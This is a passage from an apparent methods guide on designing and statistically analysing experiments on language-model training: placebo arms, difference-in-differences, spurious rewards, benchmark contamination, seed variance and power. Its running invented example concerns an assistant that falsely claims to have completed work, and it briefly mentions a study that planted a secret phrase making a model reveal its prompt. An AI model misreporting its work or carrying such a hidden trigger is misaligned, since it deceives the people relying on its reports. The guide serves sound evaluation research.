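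A good placebo has the same amount of text, format, kinds of work and training settings as the real intervention, and differs only in the feature being tested. In the BERT experiment, the placebo would have been 50,000 more training steps on text with the original pronouns. The comparison understates the effect if the ordinary conversations come from an assistant that already reports its work honestly, because they then contain some of the feature being tested.

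An arm trained on the opposite content shows whether the model learns from how the assistant behaves in the examples or only from their subject. In OpenAI's study of midtraining documents, such an arm showed that bad examples worked about as well as good ones on the chat tests. In the invented results, the opposite conversations raise the rate from 11 to 21 per cent, so the behaviour in the examples matters. The company shouldn't expect the two effects to be the same size, because a rate of 11 per cent can rise further than it can fall.

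Testing several doses makes it harder to mistake an accident in one training run for an effect. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) added the answers to benchmark questions to a model's pretraining data. Four repetitions raised its score on those questions by about 1 point, and 144 repetitions raised it by 19. Several doses also help when an intervention seems to do nothing, because a single dose may have been too small. The company should add ordinary conversations to the smaller doses, as in the half-dose arm, so that every arm gets the same total amount of training.

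Removing one ingredient at a time, as Kutasov and colleagues did with their advice data, shows which parts of the data are necessary for the effect. This method can mislead when either of two ingredients is enough to produce the effect. Removing only one of them then changes nothing, so both look unimportant unless they are also removed together.

Few companies will pay for all of these arms, especially since each needs several training runs. Which ones matter most depends on the claim. The company needs the control run to decide whether to include the honesty conversations, and it needs the placebo arm if it wants to say that the honest reports caused the improvement.

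### A small experiment with four arms

*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) combined several of these arms in an experiment on grammar. English speakers say "she donated the books to the library" but reject "she donated the library the books", although nobody teaches them that the second is wrong. According to the theory of statistical preemption, they learn this by repeatedly hearing the conventional form where the other would have worked equally well. According to a rival theory, entrenchment, hearing a verb often in any construction makes people less willing to use it in new ones.

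The experiment used the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Guo and colleagues measured resistance to the unconventional form as the average surprisal per word in the unconventional sentence minus that in the conventional one. Surprisal is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives a word. They then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 sentences in each condition, with five random seeds.

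| Arm | Fine-tuning data | Change in resistance (bits per word) |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified | Conventional form of ten verbs three times as frequent | +0.73 |
| Attenuated | Both forms of the same verbs equally frequent | −0.43 |
| Reversed | Unconventional form of the same verbs three times as frequent | −0.29 |
| Control | Balanced data for ten other verbs | +0.03 |

If the model only followed the frequencies in its fine-tuning data, the reversed and amplified arms should have had equal and opposite effects. The reversed arm's effect was less than half as large, as preemption theory predicts. But Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this could also be because ordinary text already favours the conventional form, so the amplified arm reinforced an existing tendency while the reversed arm had to overcome it. The same could happen in the company's experiment if its assistant already has a strong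 tendency to claim success.

Tripling the unconventional form makes it more common than the conventional form for any verb that takes the conventional form in less than 75 per cent of its uses. It is therefore puzzling that tripling it lowered the model's resistance less than making the two forms equally frequent did. The control verbs are also hard to interpret. If "balanced" means equal numbers of both forms, these verbs received much the same treatment as the attenuated ones and should have changed with them.

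### Difference-in-differences

Guo and colleagues measured both groups of verbs before and after fine-tuning, so their figures can illustrate a calculation called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in a treated group, T, and subtracts the change in a comparison group, C, over the same period:

effect = (T_after − T_before) − (C_after − C_before)

For the amplified arm, this is 0.73 − 0.03 = 0.70 bits. The subtraction removes anything that affected all the verbs equally, such as the general effect of training on short, artificial sentences.

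The method is most useful when nobody has trained a control run. Suppose the company also sells a smaller assistant, which received the same new tools and general training data but no honesty conversations. The main assistant's false-completion rate fell from 17 to 8 per cent, and the smaller one's fell from 25 to 20. The estimated effect of the honesty conversations is (8 − 17) − (20 − 25) = −4 percentage points.

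This estimate depends on the parallel-trends assumption, that without the intervention the treated group would have changed by as much as the comparison group did:

E[T_after(∅) − T_before] = E[C_after − C_before]

Here T_after(∅) is the rate that the main assistant would have had without the honesty conversations. The company can observe this rate only by training the control run, so the assumption can't be checked directly without it. The assumption also depends on whether changes are measured in points or as proportions. The smaller assistant's rate fell by 5 points, which is a fifth of its starting value. If the other changes would have lowered the main assistant's rate by a fifth too, it would have reached 13.6 per cent, and the effect is −5.6 points instead of −4. Measured against the control run in the earlier table, which had a rate of 13 per cent, the effect is −5 points.

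The assumption is more believable if the two assistants' rates rose and fell together over several earlier updates, although the latest update could still have affected them differently. The company also has to make sure that the intervention didn't reach the comparison group. If the smaller assistant learned from the main assistant's responses, it received some of the honesty training indirectly. A proper control run avoids most of these problems. It starts from the same checkpoint as the treated model, so the two "before" values are identical and cancel out.

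### Random rewards as a placebo

In reinforcement learning, a placebo can be a reward that has nothing to do with the quality of the answer. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used such rewards to examine a common way of training models on mathematics, in which a program checks each final answer and training makes the correct ones more likely. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with several different rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Shao and colleagues report these gains:

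| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among the model's own attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

Without the other arms, a researcher would probably have credited all 29.1 points to the correct answers. But the model gained 21.4 points in the random arm without any information about which answers were right, which leaves 7.7 points attributable to the correct rewards.

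According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such training, Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from spurious rewards or got worse. Even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the model's release.

Researchers disagree about why random rewards worked for Qwen. *Spurious Rewards* proposes that the cause is clipping, a part of the training algorithm that limits how far one step can change a probability. With random rewards, the pushes towards and away from any particular response should cancel out on average, but clipping upsets this balance in favour of whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen, for example, tends to reason in the style of computer code, which may lead to more correct answers.

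*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that Qwen2.5 had probably seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, the model reconstructed the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this explanation, hypothesising that spurious rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

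Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that neither explanation is enough. They find that clipping makes the model's outputs more predictable, but that this alone doesn't improve its scores. They also report gains on models outside the Qwen family, and propose that spurious rewards can help without contamination. They believe Qwen had not already been trained on the problems they used, because none of the datasets are among its listed sources. Searching Qwen's actual training data would give stronger evidence.

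In one experiment, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) varied the input instead of the reward. It trained a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on meaningless sequences of tokens, either alone or with an instruction to solve the maths problem. After 500 steps, accuracy differed sharply between the two conditions, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The instruction may have prompted useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforced. If so, a prompt can affect the result of training even in a placebo arm.

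*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Whatever the cause, the 7.7 points apply only to one model on one benchmark. If Qwen had memorised many of the test problems, some of the gain in the correct-reward arm may also have been recall, and random rewards might look much less effective on new problems. A company that relies on a placebo arm should therefore repeat it with a second model family and a test written after both models' training data were collected.

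### Practice on the test task

A model can also improve on a test by practising the kind of task it contains, even if nobody leaks a single question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, showed how much this can distort comparisons between models. They tested 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To compare models trained before and after November 2023, they fitted the equation

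A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r

where A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, cₑ is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead after allowing for computing power. The lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each test. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests to prepare the models for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Older models improved far more than newer ones. On both tests, the newer models' lead shrank to about half a point, which was not statistically significant.

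To check that practice could cause such a gap, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models on the practice data. These copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 points on GSM8K. When both groups received the full practice, the difference almost disappeared.

They also changed the format of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models had no clear lead when the tester took the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When the same questions listed lettered options and asked for a letter, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Since the questions were the same, familiarity with multiple choice explains this lead better than memorisation does.

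The adjustment assumes that the benefit of practice levels off, and that every model gets enough practice to reach that point. These assumptions didn't hold equally well for all tests. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the lead fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points, and on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark it fell from 1.6 to 1.3. Both differences remained significant. The practice data may have been a poor match for MMLU-Pro, because most practice questions had four options and MMLU-Pro questions have ten. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut the options to four, the remaining lead of 1.6 points was not significant.

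One objection is that the adjustment compares how well models could do after practice, while a customer usually wants to know how well they do now. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, accept this. They describe their aim as comparing "model potential" and still recommend direct tests for judging whether a model is ready for use. For the honesty claim, the adjustment could remove the effect being tested. If the company gave both assistants enough extra practice in honest reporting, their false-completion rates might become equal, even though customers would have found the new one more honest as sold.

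### Baselines that are too low

Unfamiliar tasks also make the benefits of training look larger by lowering the starting model's score. A base model may be able to solve a problem but fail to give its answer in the form the grader accepts. Fine-tuning that teaches only this form then looks like an improvement in reasoning. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much of the gain from reinforcement learning on new subjects is due to answer format. It describes one safeguard in the evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math. If the correct answer is a letter from A to E and the program has extracted something else, a further step searches the model's text for a letter. A grader without such a step could mark a correct solution wrong.

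Wang and Heckel (2026) studied this problem in mathematical reasoning in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. They cite a 2025 critique in which Hochlehnert and colleagues found that further reinforcement learning helped base models considerably but did little for models already fine-tuned on mathematics. Wang and Heckel suspected that base models gain so much partly because their starting scores are too low.

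In published results, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B outscored the base model by an average of 27 points. Every model then received a short period of extra training, first through reinforcement learning on a single problem with a known answer, then on the test's own questions, with a reward for answers that agreed with the majority of the model's attempts. The average gap nearly vanished. The versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's responses, kept a consistent advantage, so the extra training didn't make all models equal.

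This method avoids a weakness of supervised practice, whose results can depend heavily on the choice of data. With four different sets of 1,000 examples, a smaller Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points. But Wang and Heckel's practice is reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions, similar to the training with a majority-vote reward that gave Qwen a 27.1-point gain in Shao and colleagues' experiment. If Qwen has memorised the problems, this practice could bring out the stored answers. When models practised on one half of the questions, they scored almost the same on the other half, but both halves could contain memorised problems. Wang and Heckel's similar results with Llama models are more reassuring.

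A company can avoid most of this trouble by making sure that its control run can do the test. Before comparing false-completion rates, it should give both assistants the same reporting instructions and check that the grader reads both assistants' reports correctly. Otherwise, an old assistant that described its work honestly but in an unusual form would look dishonest.

### Placebos for edited prompts

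Testers face a similar problem when they change a prompt instead of a model. To find out whether a model treats men and women differently, for example, they might change a patient's gender in a medical question and see whether the answer changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) did this with 919 questions in *Compared to What?*, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 per cent of cases. When they only reworded a sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed its answer in 14.1 per cent of cases. The difference was not statistically significant.

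Changing "he" to "she" changes both the patient's gender and the wording, so the comparison needs an edit that changes only the wording. Yang and colleagues use a paraphrase, which they liken to a placebo, and try to make it alter about the same share of tokens as the edit they are testing. They re-examined MedPerturb, an earlier study that had reported that models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, and found a significantly larger effect than the paraphrase's in only 5 of 120 tests. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 6 would be significant by chance if there were no effects.

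Comparison with a paraphrase can still reveal real effects. Yang and colleagues found clear gender bias in a test where models guess people's occupations from short biographies. They also warn that counting changed answers misses smaller shifts, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. The tester should also measure the direction of the changes, because paraphrases might change answers at random while a change of gender consistently shifts them one way, even if both change answers at similar rates.

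The honesty company needs both kinds of placebo to support the claim that fine-tuning made its assistant less likely to hide failures from impatient users. It has to compare the impatient prompts with neutral rewordings of the same length, in both the fine-tuned model and the placebo arm.

### Several experiments in one training run

Many companies can afford to fine-tune several arms, but not to pretrain a large model separately for each question. Bordt and Pawelczyk therefore ran ten experiments in a single pretraining run. They retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on 210 billion tokens and changed 1.8 per cent of the data. Some changes added facts about invented people and things, some added benchmark answers, and others trained the model to reveal its prompt in response to a secret phrase. Each experiment had its own measure of success, and the original OLMo 2 was the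 control for all ten.

Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies that had used separate training runs, and reached the same general conclusions. The combined changes had little effect on the rest of the model's behaviour. On 10,000 benchmark questions that none of the experiments had used, it scored 55.15 per cent, compared with 55.51 for the original model.

This approach works only if the experiments don't interfere with each other. Let Y_i(S) be the outcome of experiment i when a training run includes the set of experiments S. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if

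Y_i({i}) and Y_i({i} ∪ T) have the same distribution

for every experiment i and every set T of the others. In other words, adding other experiments to the run makes no difference to the result of experiment i.

Before the full run, the researchers checked whether the experiments would interfere with one another. They took a partly trained checkpoint and trained it for a few more steps, replacing about 1 per cent of the text with data from one experiment, then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment and for all of them together. The results form a grid that shows how each experiment affects every outcome.

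They first tried the test on benchmarks that they expected to influence each other. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points, so the test can detect interference. When they tested their own experiments, they found no significant effect of any experiment on another's outcome. They excluded one experiment, on verbatim memorisation, because the test isn't suitable for it.

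The grid mostly shows whether running one experiment alone changes another's outcome. But an experiment could also make another more or less effective without changing its outcome by itself. Only the run that combines all the experiments would reveal this, and two such influences could cancel out in that run. Effects that build up slowly might also not appear after only a few steps of training. Bordt and Pawelczyk recommend their approach for small changes to the data, and advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviours.

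The company should therefore not combine its honesty conversations with new training on when to refuse requests, since both could make the assistant readier to say that it hasn't done something. It could instead train four arms, with neither set of conversations, each one alone, and both. Suppose that the false-completion rates are 13 per cent with neither, 8 with the honesty conversations, 11 with the refusal training and 7.5 with both. The honesty conversations then lower the rate by 5 points on their own but by only 3.5 alongside the refusal training. The interaction between them is the difference between these two effects:

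(7.5 − 11) − (8 − 13) = +1.5 points

A difference this small could easily come from chance variation between training runs. The company can measure that variation only by repeating each arm with new random seeds.

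## How many training runs and prompts are needed?

The company applies its honesty fine-tuning to a whole training run. If it trains one model with the honesty conversations and one without, it has tried the intervention only once, even if it then gives both models 10,000 prompts. With that many prompts, it can measure the difference between the two models very precisely, but it can't tell how much of the difference comes from the fine-tuning and how much from chance differences between runs, like those among the BERT models.

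### Why more responses don't replace more runs

Ecologists use the term pseudoreplication for mistaking repeated measurements for repeated treatments. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, defined it as using inferential statistics to test for a treatment effect without repeating the treatment, or with repeats that are not independent. For example, a researcher might heat one pond, leave another unheated and take 50 water samples from each. The samples can show that the ponds differ, but the ponds might have differed without the heating. Hurlbert found pseudoreplication in 27 per cent of 176 experimental studies, and in 48 per cent of those that used inferential statistics. In the company's experiment, each trained model corresponds to a pond and each response to a water sample.

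Experiments often sample from a narrower range than their hypothesis covers, and this worry holds up without any disputed terminology. The 100 water samples support a valid comparison of two ponds, but not a finding about heating. Schank rejects this worry along with the others in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, arguing that they come from misunderstandings of hypothesis testing, randomisation and independence. Hurlbert pointed out, twenty years after his original paper, that some experiments allow valid tests for treatment effects without repeating the treatment.

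The prompts are a sample too. Clark (1973), in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, criticised psychologists who tested people on a small set of words and then drew conclusions about language in general. Their statistics allowed for variation among people but treated the chosen words as though there were no others. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation among only the people or only the words found nonexistent effects at least ten times as often as they should have. A company that trained 20 models and tested them all on the same 30 prompts would avoid the mistake Hurlbert described but make the one Clark criticised.

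### How the two sources of error add up

Suppose that the company trains R models in each arm and gives them all the same prompts. If runs vary independently and by the same amount in both arms, the variance of the estimated effect is approximately

Var(estimated effect) = V_prompts + 2σ²_runs / R

V_prompts is the variance from testing a limited number of prompts and responses. σ_runs is the standard deviation of the false-completion rate between runs of the same procedure, and the factor of 2 is there because runs vary in both arms. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true effect.

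In an invented example, the company measures a 6-point fall in the rate. The standard error from sampling prompts alone is 1 point, and the standard deviation of the rate between training runs is 3 points.

| Design | Variance from prompts | Variance from runs | Standard error (points) | Effect ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run per arm, ignoring variation between runs | 1 | left out | 1.0 | 6.0 |
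| One run per arm | 1 | 18 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| One run per arm, ten times the prompts | 0.1 | 18 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Four runs per arm | 1 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

A result usually counts as statistically significant if the ratio is at least about 2. If the company ignores the variation between runs, its result looks overwhelming, but the correct ratio for one run per arm is only 1.4. Using ten times as many prompts would hardly change that ratio, because prompts contributed only 1 of the 19 units of variance. Adding three runs to each arm would nearly double it.

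More prompts can make an analysis worse if it ignores variation between training runs. If the fine-tuning did nothing, a company making this mistake would still find a significant difference about 65 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5. With ten times as many prompts, the figure would rise to about 88 per cent, because the calculated standard error would shrink while the two models would differ by as much as before.

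The company can't estimate σ_runs from the same two models, because the estimate depends on how much runs within an arm differ, and each arm has only one run. If the two rates are 14 and 8 per cent, the data can't show whether the fine-tuning lowered the rate by 6 points or did nothing while the runs happened to differ by 6. Fixing the random seed makes a run easier to repeat, but it doesn't show how runs with other seeds would have turned out.

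### Making better use of the prompts

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the main statistical tools for comparing two finished models. It treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. Its formulas have no term for training runs, so its methods can reduce V_prompts but not the variance that comes from training runs.

The simplest improvement is to give both models the same prompts and analyse the difference on each one. If s_A and s_B are the two models' scores on a prompt and n is the number of prompts, the variance of the average difference is

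[Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2Cov(s_A, s_B)] / n

Models tend to score poorly on the same prompts, so the covariance is usually positive and pairing reduces the variance of the difference between their scores without any extra evaluation. If both models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

Related prompts need a different correction, called a clustered standard error. If the company writes 20 test conversations from each outline, those 20 are partly repeats of one another, and the usual formula gives a standard error that is too small. The clustered version accounts for whether scores in the same group tend to be above or below average together. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that its clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was about three times the ordinary one, so the 9,622 questions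 gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.9 on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in many languages, and 1.1 on the reading test RACE-H.

Paraphrases of one question also form a cluster. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates its uncertainty by resampling questions together with all their paraphrases. It also cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

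Sampling several responses to each prompt reduces the variance of the average score, but only up to a limit. In an example from Miller, where questions are spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two responses per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. Adding more responses can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the responses are, because doing so changes the behaviour the tester wants to measure and can increase the variation between questions.

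*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates "prediction noise", the variation in a model's answers to a given question, from "data noise", the variation that comes from the choice of questions. Training seeds are one source of prediction noise. According to the paper, an experiment that varies only the seed, on a fixed set of questions, doesn't reveal the data noise. So the company can't tell from the spread between its runs whether it has tested enough prompts.

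Training runs also create clusters. All the responses from one model are affected by the same chance variation in its training, so an experiment with one run in each of two arms has only two clusters, however many responses it collects.

### Analysing runs and prompts together

The easiest way to allow for variation between runs is to calculate one false-completion rate for each model and compare the two groups of rates with a t-test. With few runs, the company's estimate of σ_runs could be too low, so the threshold for significance is higher. The effect must be at least 4.30 times its standard error with two runs per arm, 2.78 times with three, 2.45 with four and 2.10 with ten, compared with 1.96 for a very large number of runs.

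This t-test treats the prompts as fixed, so it shows only that the procedure lowers the rate on those particular prompts. In the example with four runs per arm, the standard error is √4.5 = 2.1 points, and the ratio of the difference between arms to the standard error is 2.8. To make a claim about the target population, the company has to add V_prompts to the variance, which lowers the ratio to 2.6. A standard approximation for combining the two sources of variance puts the significance threshold at about 2.3, so the result would be narrowly significant.

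Sellam and colleagues developed the multi-bootstrap to handle both sources in their BERT experiment. The method randomly samples the training runs with replacement, so one run may appear twice and another not at all. It samples the test items the same way, calculates the effect for the chosen runs and items, and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the results estimates the uncertainty. For a claim that the intervention helps, the p-value is the share of repetitions in which the effect has the wrong sign.

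Sellam and colleagues compared models trained from scratch on text with swapped pronouns to models given only 50,000 extra steps of it. The average correlation between bias and actual gender statistics was 0.064 lower in the models trained from scratch. The method, which resamples both runs and occupations, gave a p-value of 0.132 for this difference. Resampling only the occupations gave 0.053, and resampling only the runs gave 0.005. A researcher who had 25 models of each kind but forgot that the 60 occupations were also a sample would therefore have been very confident in an uncertain result.

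Pairing can reduce the variance from runs as well as from prompts. Sellam and colleagues could pair each original model with its treated copy because the copy started from the same pretrained model, and their multi-bootstrap drew both members of a pair together. If the paired models' results have correlation ρ, the variance from runs becomes 2σ²_runs(1 − ρ)/R. With four pairs and a correlation of 0.5, the ratio in the company's example would rise from 2.6 to 3.3. To benefit, the company would have to fine-tune several base models, each with and without the honesty conversations. Matching seeds alone may not help, because two fine-tuning runs with the same seed but different data may have little in common.

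The multi-bootstrap works badly with very few runs. With three per arm, it underestimates the variance due to runs by a third on average. With one per arm, it draws the same model every time and estimates this variance as zero, which repeats the original mistake of ignoring differences between runs.

A mixed model, a regression with several sources of random variation, is more flexible. For run r and prompt i, the company could write

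log-odds of a false claim = α + β·treatedᵣ + uᵣ + vᵢ + wᵢ·treatedᵣ

The variable treatedᵣ is 1 for runs with the honesty conversations and 0 for the others, so β is the average effect. The term uᵣ is the run's luck, vᵢ is how strongly the prompt invites false claims, and wᵢ allows the fine-tuning to work better on some prompts than on others. The regression treats u, v and w as random draws and estimates how widely each varies. If the company leaves out wᵢ, it assumes that the effect is the same on every prompt and may understate the uncertainty. The company also has to convert β from log-odds into percentage points before comparing it with the other estimates. Mixed models handle clustered prompts and missing results well, but they can't separate β from uᵣ when each arm has only one run.

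These methods support different claims:

| Analysis | What it allows for | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Paired differences between two models, clustered where prompts are related | Choice of prompts | These two models behave differently across the target population |
| t-test on one rate per run | Choice of runs | The procedure changes behaviour on these prompts |
| Multi-bootstrap or mixed model with several runs per arm | Both | The procedure changes behaviour across the target population |

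### Calculating the number of runs

Before training anything, the company can calculate its experiment's power, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. With four runs per arm, it would detect a true 6-point effect only about 60 per cent of the time. To find the number of runs it needs, it can rearrange the variance formula:

R = 2σ²_runs / [Δ² / (z_α/2 + z_β)² − V_prompts]

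Δ is the smallest effect the company wants to detect. For a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, z_α/2 + z_β is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8. The formula gives about five runs per arm for a 6-point effect, and the correction for small samples raises this to six.

To detect a 3-point effect, the company would need about 123 runs per arm with the original prompts, or 18 with ten times as many prompts. No number of runs would be enough to detect a 2-point effect with the original prompts, because the error from those prompts alone is too large. Extra prompts therefore help very little when the company has one run per arm, but they can greatly reduce the training needed when it has several runs per arm and is looking for a small effect.

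If the claim concerns only two finished models, the run term disappears. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference with 80 per cent power takes 969 independent questions, so he suggests new tests have at least 1,000. He assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, but 969 matches a correlation of one third. With 0.5, about 730 questions would be enough. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, cites a 2020 finding by Card and colleagues that test sets of standard size are too small for many of the differences that papers report as significant.

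### How much training runs vary in practice

The company needs an estimate of σ_runs for these calculations, and published figures range from negligible to very large. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found that changing the seed mattered more than any change they had made to their data or training method. They were teaching a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek using LoRA. This form of fine-tuning reduces the compute needed by training small added matrices and leaving the original parameters unchanged. After building five new sets of training data to try to raise the model's accuracy, they repeated one training run with different seeds. On the same 1,000 questions, the three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent.

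The highest and lowest of the three scores were 7.7 points apart, more than the largest difference they had found between two training methods (6.3 points), so they withdrew or corrected five conclusions. If anything, 7.7 points is too low a threshold. The three scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 6.2 points, and differences of up to 12 points would not be unusual.

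Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 runs per arm to detect the 6.3-point difference with 90 per cent power, and about 40 to detect a 3.2-point difference. But three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely, and its 95 per cent confidence interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Detecting the 6.3-point difference could therefore take anywhere from 3 to about 400 runs per arm. The three runs used only one training method and one model. That model uses a small share of its parameters for each token, and models with other architectures may vary less between runs. Both researchers work for the company that released the fine-tuned models, but their finding invalidated their own results, which hardly serves the company's interests.

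There is good but not conclusive evidence for one difference between training methods. During the project, Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained six models only on examples with written reasoning, and nine on such examples followed by ordinary conversations. The first group averaged 73.6 per cent and the second 66.7. When they shuffled the group labels among all 15 models, a difference this large was very rare (p = 0.0008). However, the models had also trained on different versions of the data, and shuffling labels only among models with the same version gave a p-value of 0.125. That test had only 16 possible arrangements, so its p-value could not have been lower than 0.0625.

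Some aspects of behaviour varied much less between runs than accuracy did. All three repeated runs reasoned almost entirely in Greek, and their typical reasoning length ranged only from 132 to 152 words. But the share of responses that left out the requested answer line ranged from 3 to 41 per cent. The honesty company's false completion rate could also vary widely between runs, because it too depends on how an assistant reports its work.

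Other studies don't suggest that behaviour is generally steadier than accuracy. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B with three seeds each and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as changing a decision when the same facts appear in different words. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than MMLU scores did. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Averaging over seeds helped, but the averages correlated only moderately with the biases of the originally released models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites evidence that the seed also affects how harmful a model becomes after fine-tuning on harmless data.

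Variation between runs can differ greatly from task to task, even for one model. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five seeds on 13 tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy (which they call the variance) was 0.07 points on a task about duplicate questions and 18.2 points on one version of a logical entailment test. A spread of 18 points around an average of 69.6 per cent suggests that some runs hardly learned the task. Tasks with larger training sets tended to vary less, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

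In other experiments, the effect is so large that repeating the runs makes little difference to the conclusion. In the grammar experiment by Guo and colleagues, resistance to the unconventional form rose by 0.66 to 0.84 bits across the five seeds in the amplified arm, while the change in the control arm was never more than 0.06 bits. Any single pair of runs would have led to the right conclusion, but Guo and colleagues needed the repeated runs to know that.

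### Changes on individual prompts

Two models with the same average can still behave differently on many prompts. Zhou and colleagues measured how often models trained with different seeds gave the same answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy varied by only about 0.2 points, yet two models disagreed on about 5 per cent of the questions. On WiC, a test of word meanings, the standard deviation was 2.8 points and the models disagreed on 21 per cent. (Zhou and colleagues highlight a more extreme case, the paraphrase test MRPC, but their figures for it can't all be right. They give an average accuracy of 90 per cent and say that two models were both correct on only 52 per cent of items. Two models with that accuracy must both be correct on at least 80 per cent.)

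Developers who test each prompt once can easily be wrong about which prompts the model now responds to differently. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two versions of Llama and two of Qwen on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, with ten responses per question from each model. Cacioli adapted the Reliable Change Index, which psychologists use to judge whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error could explain. For each question, the index divides the change in the share of correct answers by the estimated standard error of that change. A change counts as reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

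For the Llama models, Cacioli compared this method with single-shot testing, which uses one response per question and always takes the most probable next token. Single-shot testing missed 179 (42 per cent) of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. Of the 329 questions it flagged as changed, 83 (25 per cent) had not reliably changed. Those 83 are about 5 per cent of all the unchanged questions, although the paper's abstract gives that share as 25 per cent.

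The index can also be wrong. For the Llama pair, a change of two correct answers out of ten was enough to count as reliable. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten responses will differ by at least that much about half the time, so some of the 425 changes may have been noise. The paper also gives inconsistent totals of reliable changes for the Llama pair, about 426 in one place and 591 in another.

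The newer version of Qwen scored 2.8 points higher on average, but that average combines improvements on 306 questions with declines on 254. Cacioli shuffled the version labels and found that chance could explain that many declines, but not quite that many improvements.

If the honesty company wants to tell customers which kinds of job the new assistant handles better, it should therefore run each job several times. Even a reliable change on one job is only a difference between two particular models, because another run of the same fine-tuning might fix a different set of jobs.

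### When the company can afford only one run

With one run per arm, the company can still support the conclusion that this particular fine-tuned assistant makes fewer false completion claims than this particular control model. It should say that its confidence interval accounts for the choice of prompts but not for variation between runs. For example, *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), a paper on models that interpret time series, states that each training configuration ran once and that its confidence intervals "do not describe variation across training runs". Tice and colleagues' error bars also leave out this variation.

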